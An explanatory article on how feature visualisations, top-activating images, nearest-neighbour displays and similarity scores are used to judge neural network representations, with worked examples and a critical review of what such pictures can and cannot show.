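# Feature visualisation and the measured similarity of neural network representations

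## Representations, pictures of them, and the claims pictures are used to support

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by computing thousands or millions of intermediate numbers. Training on examples determines how the network computes those numbers, and no programmer decides what any of them should stand for. Researchers have two main kinds of evidence about what they stand for. They can look at pictures, such as the photographs that produce the highest values of one of the numbers, or they can compute a score that compares the numbers from two networks, or from two stages of one network, on the same inputs. People use both to judge what a network represents and whether another network represents the same thing. The two can disagree because they draw on different parts of the data.

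### Layers, units and activations

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's list of numbers and returns a new list. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the network as a chain of functions, f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾, one per layer.

Every number in that list comes from a neuron. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative, a step called ReLU ("rectified linear unit"). In symbols, the neuron computes ReLU(Wx + b), and the result is its activation for that input. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply each small filter at every position of the image, and all the activations from one filter make up a channel. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos,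 Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) follows standard usage in calling either a single neuron or a single convolutional channel a "unit".

Researchers can record a layer's activations for n images as a matrix with one row per image and one column per unit. Klabunde and colleagues call this matrix the layer's representation. A channel produces a grid of activations for each image, so researchers either average the grid into one number or flatten it, giving each position its own column. The matrix depends on the images as much as on the network. If none of the images contains a dog, for example, the matrix holds no information about how the layer responds to dogs.

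### Three kinds of picture and one kind of score

A feature visualisation is an image optimised to strongly activate a chosen unit, and it often looks odd. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the insides of image classifiers, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe an image with impossible geometry that still makes clear what a dog-head unit responds to.

Top-activating images are the real photographs with the highest values in one column of the matrix. Nearest neighbours are the images whose rows lie closest to the row of an image the researcher has picked, so they reflect all the units in the layer together.

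A similarity score is a function that takes two representation matrices, computed from the same images, and returns one number, without using any picture of the representations. Corresponding rows must represent the same image, but the matrices may have different numbers of columns. One widely used score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1 and compares how two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another.

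### Three claims

The most modest claim people use pictures to support is about what one unit responds to, and even this takes more evidence than it might seem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a language-model neuron for the concept "blue". The neuron's activation should be large when the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation should push the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Top-activating examples bear directly on only the first condition, and they leave out inputs with middling activations. They don't show how the neuron affects the output. Olah and colleagues use seven lines of evidence to argue that certain units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves. Only two of the seven are pictures of the usual kinds. The others include drawn curves at many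 angles, rotated photographs, and a reading of the weights that connect the units to their neighbours.

A stronger claim is that two units respond to the same thing. Olah and colleagues report finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They also propose that analogous features form across models and tasks, a claim they call speculative. Two units match in this sense only if their activations rise and fall together over the whole range of inputs, including the many images that appear in neither unit's pictures.

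The strongest claim is that two layers, or two networks, represent inputs in the same way. This claim covers every unit and every relation between images. Suppose layers P and Q have only two units each, and each contains a unit whose pictures show dog faces. The table gives made-up activations for four photographs.

| Photograph | P, unit 1 | P, unit 2 | Q, unit 1 | Q, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
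| Dog | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Cat on a red cushion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Red car | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Blue lorry | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The dog-face units respond identically to these images, and no picture of either unit would distinguish them, but the layers arrange the photographs differently. Layer P gives the red car and the blue lorry identical rows and the cat a different one, because its other unit responds to vehicles. Layer Q gives the car and the cat identical rows, because its other unit responds to red. Concluding from the shared dog-face unit that both layers represent images in the same way would therefore be wrong for three of the four images. Real layers can differ in many more units. One layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, in which Geirhos and colleagues manipulated the pictures, has 512 units, so finding one matching pair between two layers of that size leaves 511 units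 in each unexamined.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. If we treat the two columns of layer P as coordinates on a sheet of paper and rotate the sheet by 45 degrees, the dog moves to (6.4, 6.4), the cat stays at (0, 0), and the car and lorry move to (−4.2, 4.2). This requires a layer whose activations can be negative, as they can before the ReLU step. The distances between photographs don't change. But no unit now has a nonzero activation for the dog alone, as the first one did, and the second responds to the dog and to both vehicles. Pictures of the units would therefore look quite different.

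Whether the rotated layer counts as the same representation depends on what "the same" means. Klabunde and colleagues define sameness by listing which changes to a matrix to ignore. Reordering the columns is nearly always on the list because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Rotation is often on it because it preserves distances and angles between rows, though they point out that ignoring rotation makes no sense where each axis has a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark".

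### Correlation, rank correlation and cosine similarity

Comparing two columns, or two rows, requires a number that measures how similar the two lists are. For example, on the same three images, unit A might have activations 1, 2, 3, unit B 1, 2, 9, and unit C 3, 2, 1.

Correlation (Pearson's correlation coefficient) measures how closely two lists follow a straight-line relation. Subtracting each list's mean leaves −1, 0, 1 for A and −3, −2, 5 for B. Multiplying these pair by pair and adding the products gives 3 + 0 + 5 = 8. The correlation is this sum divided by the product of the two mean-subtracted lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of its summed squares. Here that is 8 / (√2 × √38) ≈ 8 / 8.72 ≈ 0.92. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, −1 a perfect falling line, and 0 no straight-line relation.

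Spearman's rank correlation replaces each number with its rank, from smallest to largest, and then computes the correlation of the ranks. A and B both become 1, 2, 3, so the size of the unusually large 9 no longer has any effect and their rank correlation is exactly 1.

Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow from the origin and gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It does not subtract the means first. For A and C, it is (3 + 4 + 3) / (√14 × √14) = 10/14, or 0.71.

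| Pair | Correlation | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A and C | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.71 |

A and C behave in exactly opposite ways, but their cosine similarity is still fairly high because all the numbers are positive. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so the cosine between two units cannot fall below zero, and a value of 0.7 may mean little. The choice of measure does not always matter this much. Geirhos and colleagues use rank correlation to compare a layer's activations for pairs of images, and report that ordinary correlation and cosine similarity give the same results in their experiment.

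Three images are far too few for a real comparison. They can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated units would reach a perfect rank correlation about one time in six.

### Units that respond to several things

In the dog-face example, each unit of P and Q responded to a single kind of thing, but many real units respond to several. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They argue that no subtle feature common to cats and cars explains this, since the unit's feature visualisation shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Researchers call such units "polysemantic". The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units.

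*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) illustrates the range of neuron responses using the 50 samples that activate each neuron most. One neuron was active only on the parts of images related to lamps. Another responded to people in some images and brackets in others, and a third responded to both donuts and carrots.

If a unit responds to several things, a single optimised image may show only one of them, or it may blend them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work that starts the optimisation from different initial images to obtain a separate picture for each concept. *VITAL* (2025), which proposes a newer visualisation method, shows four pictures from an older method, MACO, that strongly activate for unrelated concepts, alongside the same concepts separated out.

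Relying on top-activating images is a bigger problem when comparing units than when describing one. Suppose two units both have cat faces as their nine top-activating images, but one also responds, a little less strongly, to cars. The images would not show this difference. A correlation between the units' activations would reveal it if computed over a dataset with many cars, but not if computed over photographs of pets.

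### Validity

People who design tests have long distinguished a test that looks good from one that supports the conclusions drawn from it. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) borrows from political science the question of whether reported measurements adequately reflect the concept they are meant to measure. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), following the psychologist Samuel Messick, emphasises the inferences people draw from a score rather than the test itself. This second version is the useful one for pictures of a network. Validity here means that the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws about representations, so the same picture can be valid evidence for one claim and not for another. For example, nine photographs of dogs are good evidence that dog faces activate a unit, weak evidence that nothing else does, and almost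 no evidence about the layer.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists three kinds of validity for AI evaluations, which apply fairly well to claims based on pictures of representations. Construct validity would require that judgements of visual similarity reflect similarity of activations, and not a shared colour scheme or artefacts of one optimisation method. Content validity would require that the pictures cover everything the unit responds to, which is difficult for polysemantic units. External validity would require the conclusion to hold on images from other sources.

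Whether a picture is pleasing or easy to name has little to do with whether it is faithful to the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that an evocative graphic can give a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it is faithful. They repeat an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár. A neuron may respond to white noise, which looks like television static, yet an optimisation method searching for its single best input may return a plain grey square. The square is tidy and easy to name, but it looks nothing like the images the neuron mostly responds to.

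Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Researchers found that many saliency methods gave nearly the same map even after all the network's parameters were reset to random values, and that a simple edge detector produced similar pictures. The maps looked sensible because people notice edges, so their plausibility was not evidence about the network. There is no obvious reason why pictures of units would avoid this problem, and researchers can test them with the same kind of control.

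Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish evidence that two things occur together from evidence that changing one changes the other. They argue that evidence of co-occurrence, the weaker kind, does not support causal claims. Top-activating images and nearest neighbours provide only this weaker evidence. Feature visualisation does somewhat better because, as Olah and colleagues point out, the optimisation put everything in the image there to raise the activation. But it shows what causes the unit to activate, not how the unit then affects the network's output. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would prefer a description of a component to cover both.

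Pictures are a reasonable source of hypotheses. Sharkey and colleagues say that initial descriptions should count as hypotheses until someone has validated them, and they complain that the field has regularly mistaken such hypotheses for established conclusions. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploration but not for confirmation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also calls for a comparison with an explicit null, such as a network of the same design with random weights, and a plain statement of whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

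## Images optimised to activate a unit

Activation maximisation, the procedure that produces feature visualisations, adjusts an image to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Unlike training, it leaves the network's weights unchanged. Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009. Searching a dataset for the image that most activates a unit can only find existing images. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, call that restriction needless, since an optimiser can build an image from scratch. In passages that Geirhos and colleagues quote, Erhan and colleagues suggest that the optimised pattern could be a good "first-order representation" of what a unit does, but doubt that a simple picture would exist for units in higher layers once the images got large.

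### From noise to a picture

Let f(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on image x. The goal is the image x* with the highest activation, written x* = arg max f(x). The standard way to look for it is gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network to get f(x).
3. Compute the gradient ∂f/∂x, which gives, for every pixel, how fast f would rise if that pixel became brighter.
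4. Change every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises f: x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, a and b, and the unit computes f = 2a − b. The gradient is 2 for a and −1 for b. Starting from a = b = 0.5 with η = 0.1, one step gives a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, and the activation rises from 0.5 to 1.0. Further steps raise a to the top of the pixel range and lower b to the bottom, so the final image is a white pixel next to a black one. A real unit's gradient changes from step to step, and the optimisation can stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest, so different starting noise can lead to different images.

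The same procedure can target a whole channel, a whole layer or an output class. For each class, a classifier computes a number called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Researchers usually maximise the logit. If there are only two classes and both have a logit of 2, each gets a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second logit to 0 raises the first class's probability to 0.88 without adding any evidence for it, so an optimiser can increase a class's probability just by lowering the other logits. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, reports that maximising logits gives better-looking images, but acknowledges that this may simply be because softmax is harder to optimise through.

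### Getting rid of the noise

Plain gradient ascent produces an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert attribute part of the noise to checkerboard patterns in the gradient, created by layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones. They also connect it to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that cause a network to misclassify them.

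Much of the work since 2009 has been a search for a good regulariser, a term or constraint that steers the optimiser towards natural-looking images. In the simplest form, the goal is arg max f(x) − λR(x), where R is large for unnatural images and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, and Nguyen and colleagues blurred the image during optimisation. Both methods also remove real fine detail, such as edges. Also in 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues shifted the image slightly at random before each step, so that the optimiser strengthens only patterns that still activate the unit after small shifts. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues searched only among images that a generative network could produce. This approach gives the most realistic pictures, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which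 from the generator.

The 2017 method combined random transformations with a change of variables. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimise the waves instead of the pixels, and scale them so that fine waves no longer dominate. This change of variables affects which peak of f the optimisation reaches, but not where the peaks are.

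### MACO and VITAL

The 2017 method worked less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. They made pictures for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and found that on average the pictures had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. They saw no such excess in pictures made with the older networks LeNet and VGG.

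Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over natural photographs. The image is x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)), where r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ converts waves into pixels. The optimiser adjusts only φ, which halves the number of values to find and removes λ. They justify fixing the magnitudes with experiments in which people were more sensitive to differences in phase than in magnitude. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, whereas the 2017 method used at least a dozen on networks like VGG.

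Because MACO fixes the magnitudes, all its images have the same balance of coarse and fine detail, whichever unit or network they come from. When two MACO images are alike in this respect, that is not evidence that their units are similar.

*VITAL* adjusts the generated image until the activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as those of reference images, instead of maximising the activation. The references are 50 photographs of the class or, for a unit inside the network, the 50 patches of photographs that activate the unit most. Suppose a channel has activations 5, 1 and 3 at three positions of the generated image, and the references' sorted values average 0, 2 and 4. VITAL pairs the values by rank, so the targets are 4, 0 and 2. The mean squared difference is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, and gradient descent reduces it. An image that repeats the same dog face ten times would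 have too many high values in the dog-face channels, so this loss discourages the repetition common in older visualisations.

VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the target unit. Without this step, the image for a unit that responds to birds' beaks might be full of grass, because birds in photographs often stand on grass.

The VITAL team fed each method's class pictures back to the network that produced them and to CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the pictures' features are from those of photographs. All results are for ResNet-50.

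| Images | ResNet-50 picks the intended class | CLIP picks the intended class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |
| 2017 Fourier method, 224 pixels | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO, 224 pixels | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| MACO, 1,024 pixels | 2.1% | 1.6% | 495 |
| VITAL, 224 pixels | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |

The scores in the second column are low even though the Fourier method and MACO optimised the logit in question. Raising one logit doesn't ensure that it ends up higher than the other 999. For example, ResNet-50 classified a MACO picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with coral reef in second place.

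*VITAL*'s supplement describes MACO's 1,024-pixel images as more readable than its 224-pixel ones, but calls this a subjective impression that did not carry over to the scores. Every score in the two MACO rows is worse at 1,024 pixels. The same happened with ConvNeXt, another classifier, where accuracy on MACO's images fell from 66.1% to 21.1%. Some of the drop may come from shrinking a large image for models that expect 224 pixels.

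### How much of the look comes from the regulariser

VITAL's own scores need some caution, because they don't show that a picture contains what the unit responds to and leaves out what it ignores. A method that copies the activations of 50 photographs of tigers should produce something that the network classifies as a tiger, and a low FID also follows from the design. CLIP provides a fairer test because it played no part in the optimisation, but it measures whether the picture depicts a tiger, as the reference photographs already do.

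An experiment in the supplement separates the references' contribution from the network's. The team corrupted the reference photographs at three levels of severity and made new pictures for the same ResNet-50 classes. ResNet-50 recognised at least 99.8% of the new pictures at every level. CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% with clean references to 47.3% with the most corrupted ones, and the FID nearly doubled, from 59 to 113. The network and its units were the same throughout, so a good part of what made the pictures readable came from the references.

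Researchers also tune these methods by eye. For one figure, Geirhos and colleagues stopped the optimisation when the result looked best, after anywhere from 6 to 512 steps, and they say there is no principled way to choose. When researchers pick settings that make the images legible, that legibility is hard to treat as evidence about the network.

Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same Fourier method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The transformer's pictures were more abstract and diffuse, which they attribute to its reliance on global attention instead of local filters. The cause could also be a regulariser that suits convolutional networks better. Fel and colleagues found that a similar method leaves too much fine detail in a transformer's pictures, and VITAL produced pictures for another vision transformer that were clear enough for CLIP to identify 68.2% of them,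 compared with 64.8% of photographs. The pictures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe the choice of regulariser as a trade-off. Weak regularisation keeps out misleading correlations but produces images unlike the inputs the network receives in use, while strong regularisation produces realistic images but can bring the correlations back. The claim that everything in a visualisation is there because it raises the activation therefore holds best for unregularised images, which are too noisy to interpret.

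### What a single best image hides

Even a perfect optimiser would show only the peak of a unit's response. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. Both respond to stripes of a certain width and orientation, but a simple cell responds only when the stripes are in a particular position, while a complex cell responds wherever they fall. In a realistic model of a complex cell, the activation stays above 80% of its maximum for every position, but one position still activates the model slightly more than the rest. Activation maximisation finds that position and produces a single striped patch, the same as for a simple cell.

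Their remedy is to optimise several images at once, adding a reward for the distance between the two most similar ones. On a layer of VGG-19 with 256 units, they could increase that distance by a factor of 2 to about 100 while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum. They could not do this on a network with random weights, so VGG-19 had learned to ignore those differences. Two units with matching images may therefore differ widely in what else they respond to.

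### What can a maximum and a minimum tell you?

Geirhos and colleagues turn this worry into a mathematical argument. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. Their first premise is that a visualisation gives the viewer the exact image that maximises f, the exact image that minimises it, and both activations. This premise is generous, since real optimisers may find neither image.

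The second premise is that understanding f means being able to predict its output on other inputs. Researchers claim that visualisations reveal what a unit detects or what a model is "really looking for", and anyone who knew this should be able to make at least rough predictions. Geirhos and colleagues consider three levels of success: predicting f(x) exactly, predicting it within a chosen error, and predicting only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The viewer may use any rule to turn the visualisation into predictions, and the score is the largest error over all inputs.

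For example, the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x¹⁰, for x between 0 and 1, both have their minimum, 0, at x = 0 and their maximum, 1, at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. At x = 0.8, f gives 0.8 and g gives about 0.11, but a viewer who has only the visualisation must make the same prediction for both. Guessing 0.8 is right for f but wrong by 0.69 for g, and guessing about 0.45, halfway between, is wrong by about 0.35 for both. The viewer can't even tell whether the activation is closer to its maximum, as it is for f, or to its minimum, as it is for g.

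In the baseline given by Proposition 1, someone who always guesses the midpoint between the unit's minimum and maximum activation is never wrong by more than half the range. This requires only those two values, not the pictures or any insight into the unit.

Theorem 1 proves that no rule can guarantee anything better, even for a viewer who knows that f is a neural network. The proof for one input uses two functions with the same extremes. One stays at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme points, then rises in a straight line to the maximum. The other starts rising immediately in a straight line, reaches the maximum by the halfway point and stays there. At the halfway point, one function is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, so any prediction is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. Theorem 2 uses the same pair at the same point to rule out even the weakest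 kind of success.

Geirhos and colleagues then ask how much a viewer would have to know about f in advance for the visualisation to become informative.

| What the viewer already knows about f | Can they predict f(x), exactly or within a chosen error? | Can they tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits some dataset as well as possible | No | No |
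| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The functions x and x¹⁰ are both increasing and convex, so knowing either property would not help a viewer tell them apart. Knowing that a function is convex does reduce the unavoidable error, from half the range to a quarter at best. A limit on the slope helps only if it is tight. If the slope can't exceed 1, only a straight line can get from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1. If it can reach 2, both functions from the proof are possible, and the viewer can only guess between them.

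The weighted-sum row is perhaps the most surprising, because weighted sums are so simple. For example, suppose two units receive the same two pixels, with values a and b that range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first unit computes 0.9a + 0.1(1 − b), and the second computes 0.1a + 0.9(1 − b). Both reach their maximum of 1 when a is white and b is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed, so optimisation produces the same images for both units. But when both pixels are white, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

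### Do the premises describe real units and real users?

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on how well the premises match the way people use visualisations.

Regularised pictures do not exactly maximise a unit's activation. The VITAL paper compared generated images with the 50 photographs that most activated each of 90 neurons inside ResNet-50. The chance that a generated image activated the neuron more than one of these photographs did was about 31% for the Fourier method, 26% for MACO and 56% for VITAL. Geirhos and colleagues, using the 2017 method, usually found much higher activations for visualisations than for photographs, so the result seems to depend on the set-up. Missing the maximum would normally make a picture less informative, but regularisation can also add information, as Geirhos and colleagues point out for weighted sums. With a penalty on strong departures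 from grey, the two two-pixel units would have different best images. The first unit's image would have a bright a and a nearly grey b, and the second's would have a nearly grey a and a dark b.

The error measure is also strict, because it takes the largest error over every possible image, including television static, while most users care about photographs. But the proof also limits how low the average error can be. If the extremes are at 0 and 1, the two functions in the proof differ by half the range on average, so any rule has an average error of at least a quarter of the range on one of them. This average covers all inputs, so we can infer little from it about the small fraction of possible images that look like photographs.

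The biggest limitation of the theorems is that they don't establish what happens in typical networks. They show that for every unit a viewer reads correctly, there is another possible unit with the same picture that the viewer would read wrongly, but they don't show that training ever produces the second unit. The row for networks that fit a dataset has the same limitation, because the proof uses a dataset chosen to suit the function it needs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case. They argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how often this happens.

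There is some evidence that visualisations are more reliable for trained units. People who see visualisations of a unit predict better than chance which of two photographs activates it more. Geirhos and colleagues reply that those viewers would do worse than chance on the matching counterexamples, and that nobody knows how to tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. The first objection matters little in practice if the counterexamples are rare in trained networks. The second is harder to dismiss, because a researcher can't infer from above-chance performance across many units whether to trust the visualisation of a particular one.

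They also tested their theory's prediction that units which behave more like straight-line functions should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they compared how sharply the gradient changed direction at the start of the optimisation with how well people had interpreted the unit. Units with smaller changes tended to be easier to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). The correlation weakened when they included more of the optimisation, and a second measure of straightness showed almost no correlation (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

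Users often have more than two pictures, but the theorems still apply if the extra ones are optimised images or top-activating photographs, because two functions can share five or ten peaks and still differ close to them. Photographs from the middle of the activation range can help tell such functions apart. One example at x = 0.8, with its activation, would distinguish x from x¹⁰. With a random sample of photographs and their activations, a researcher can estimate how often a description of the unit fails on photographs of the same kind. This doesn't guarantee that the description holds for every image, but few users need that guarantee.

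### Exploring and confirming

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who popularised feature visualisation, wrote in 2017 that it would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding" alone, and presented it as a building block to combine with other tools. A year later, Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledged that the earlier work had left out how neurons connect to what the network does in practice. By 2020 Olah and colleagues were also studying the weights between units. One could therefore argue that the theorems refute a use that the method's developers had already warned against. This defence is partly fair, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also wrote in 2017 that optimisation can show what a model is really looking for, which is the kind of claim Geirhos and colleagues set out to test.

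The method worked well in an example from *Feature Visualization*. A single optimised image for one GoogLeNet unit had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The authors then optimised several images together, rewarding differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so they changed their guess to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported the new guess, and included one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

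This fits the advice to use visualisations for exploring hypotheses but not for confirming them, which Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues repeat on their conference poster. A wrong hypothesis does little harm during exploration because a later test can reject it, but using the picture as that test removes the protection. The paper advises researchers always to combine visualisations with other methods, such as dataset examples. It also recommends that developers of new visualisation methods check whether their images activate the network's layers as photographs do. The 2017 method's images largely failed to do so in InceptionV1.

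Geirhos and colleagues show that a supplier who wants to hide how a network works can alter it so that its visualisations change but its behaviour on natural images hardly does. They conclude that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, should not rely on feature visualisations of a network that someone else trained.

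## Nearest neighbours and top-activating images

Photographs avoid some of the problems of optimised images. They need no regulariser, and a network processes them as it does any other natural input. Geirhos and colleagues point out that top-activating images would therefore pass the check that the 2017 method's images largely failed in InceptionV1. They also warn that someone who controls a network could alter it so that a unit's top-activating images mislead. Even without tampering, a display contains only a few photographs out of thousands or millions, and which ones appear depends on several choices by the researcher.

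### How researchers build the displays

To display a unit's top-activating images, a researcher runs a pool of images through the network, sorts them by the unit's activation and prints the first few. A nearest-neighbour display uses a whole layer:

1. Choose a layer, a pool of images, and a way to measure the distance between two rows of the activation matrix.
2. Choose a query image and compute its row.
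3. Compute the distance from that row to the row of every image in the pool.
4. Sort the pool from nearest to farthest, and print the query followed by the first few images.

Neuroscientists ranked images this way before machine-learning researchers did. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers tested a single brain cell with various images and found that it responded strongly to edges at a particular angle.

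A well-known early neighbour grid comes from the 2012 paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton on the image classifier later called AlexNet. They printed five test images, each followed by the six training images whose activations in the last hidden layer (4,096 units) were closest to its own by Euclidean distance. The dogs and elephants in the grid appeared in many poses, and the neighbours were generally not close to the test image in pixel values. Five examples are enough to show that the layer could group images by something other than their pixels, but too few to show how often it did so.

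### What each choice changes

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two rows, while cosine distance depends only on the angle between them. Suppose a layer has two units and the query's row is (2, 1). An image with row (8, 4) points in the same direction, so its cosine similarity to the query is 1, but its Euclidean distance is 6.7. An image with row (1, 2) has a cosine similarity of only 0.8, but its Euclidean distance is 1.4. The first image is therefore the nearer neighbour by cosine distance, and the second is nearer by Euclidean distance. Cosine distance ignores how strongly the layer responds overall, which is useful if the researcher cares only about the mix of active units.

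Scaling every row to length 1 makes Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank the images identically, because the squared Euclidean distance between two rows is then 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to search pools of up to 15 million images.

For a convolutional channel, the researcher also has to turn a grid of activations into one number. Suppose that, on a grid of 49 positions, one image activates a single position at 10 and the rest at 0, while another activates every position at 1. The first image ranks higher by maximum (10 against 1) but lower by average (0.2 against 1). *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) notes that the maximum selects images with more localised features, which can be harder to interpret because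 the relevant part may be small. A similar choice affects nearest neighbours. Averaging each channel puts images of a dog on the left and a dog on the right close together, whereas flattening the grid can put them far apart.

A search can only return images from its pool, so in a small pool an unrelated image can be the nearest neighbour because there is nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues measured the effect of pool size with DINOv2, a vision model, and 1,024 query images from Wikipedia. The average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour was 0.799 in a pool of 1,024 images and 0.906 in a pool of about a million. An unrelated neighbour in a small pool is therefore weak evidence that the layer fails to distinguish the two images.

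The number of images shown is mostly a matter of habit. For top-activating images, the 2019 survey describes nine as common practice.

Neighbour displays also depend on which queries the researcher prints. If the neighbours look sensible for 60% of queries, a researcher who tries 100 queries will have about 60 good rows and can easily fill a five-row figure. Five random queries would all produce good rows only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Even if eight random queries all produced good rows, the true success rate could still be as low as 69% at the usual 95% confidence level. Readers need to know how the researcher chose the queries, and random selection is the easiest method to interpret.

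### Below the top few

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduces a method for naming what units respond to. For the most interpretable units in one layer of ResNet-18 and one of ResNet-50, it also shows random samples from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of images by activation. The descriptions matched the top 0.1% quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different concepts. The descriptions continued to match better for simple features, such as colours, than for complex ones.

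Part of this drift is unavoidable. Suppose the pool has 50,000 photographs, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, and a unit responds more strongly to every photograph of one class than to any other photograph. Those 50 photographs fill the top 0.1%. The top 1% contains 500 photographs, so the other 450 show something else, even if the unit barely responds to them. *CLIP-Dissect* gives a similar explanation. To find out whether a unit responds to the other images, a researcher has to look at their activations as well as their ranks.

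Other evidence suggests that lower activations matter. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. It also reports that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different from the top images, and that people can't reliably predict them from those images.

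*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) begins with a model that had learned a known bias. The images with the highest activations did not reveal the bias, but images from the middle of the range did. This could happen if a unit's top images all showed waterbirds on water, because we couldn't tell from them whether the unit responds to the birds or to the water. An image of a waterbird on land with a middling activation would help separate the two.

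### Two units with the same nine photographs

The two cat-face units described earlier had the same top images but responded differently to cars. In a more extreme case, two units have the same nine top-activating images in a pool of 1,000, but their activations on the other 991 are unrelated. Their displays match perfectly, but this doesn't show how similar the units are across the whole pool.

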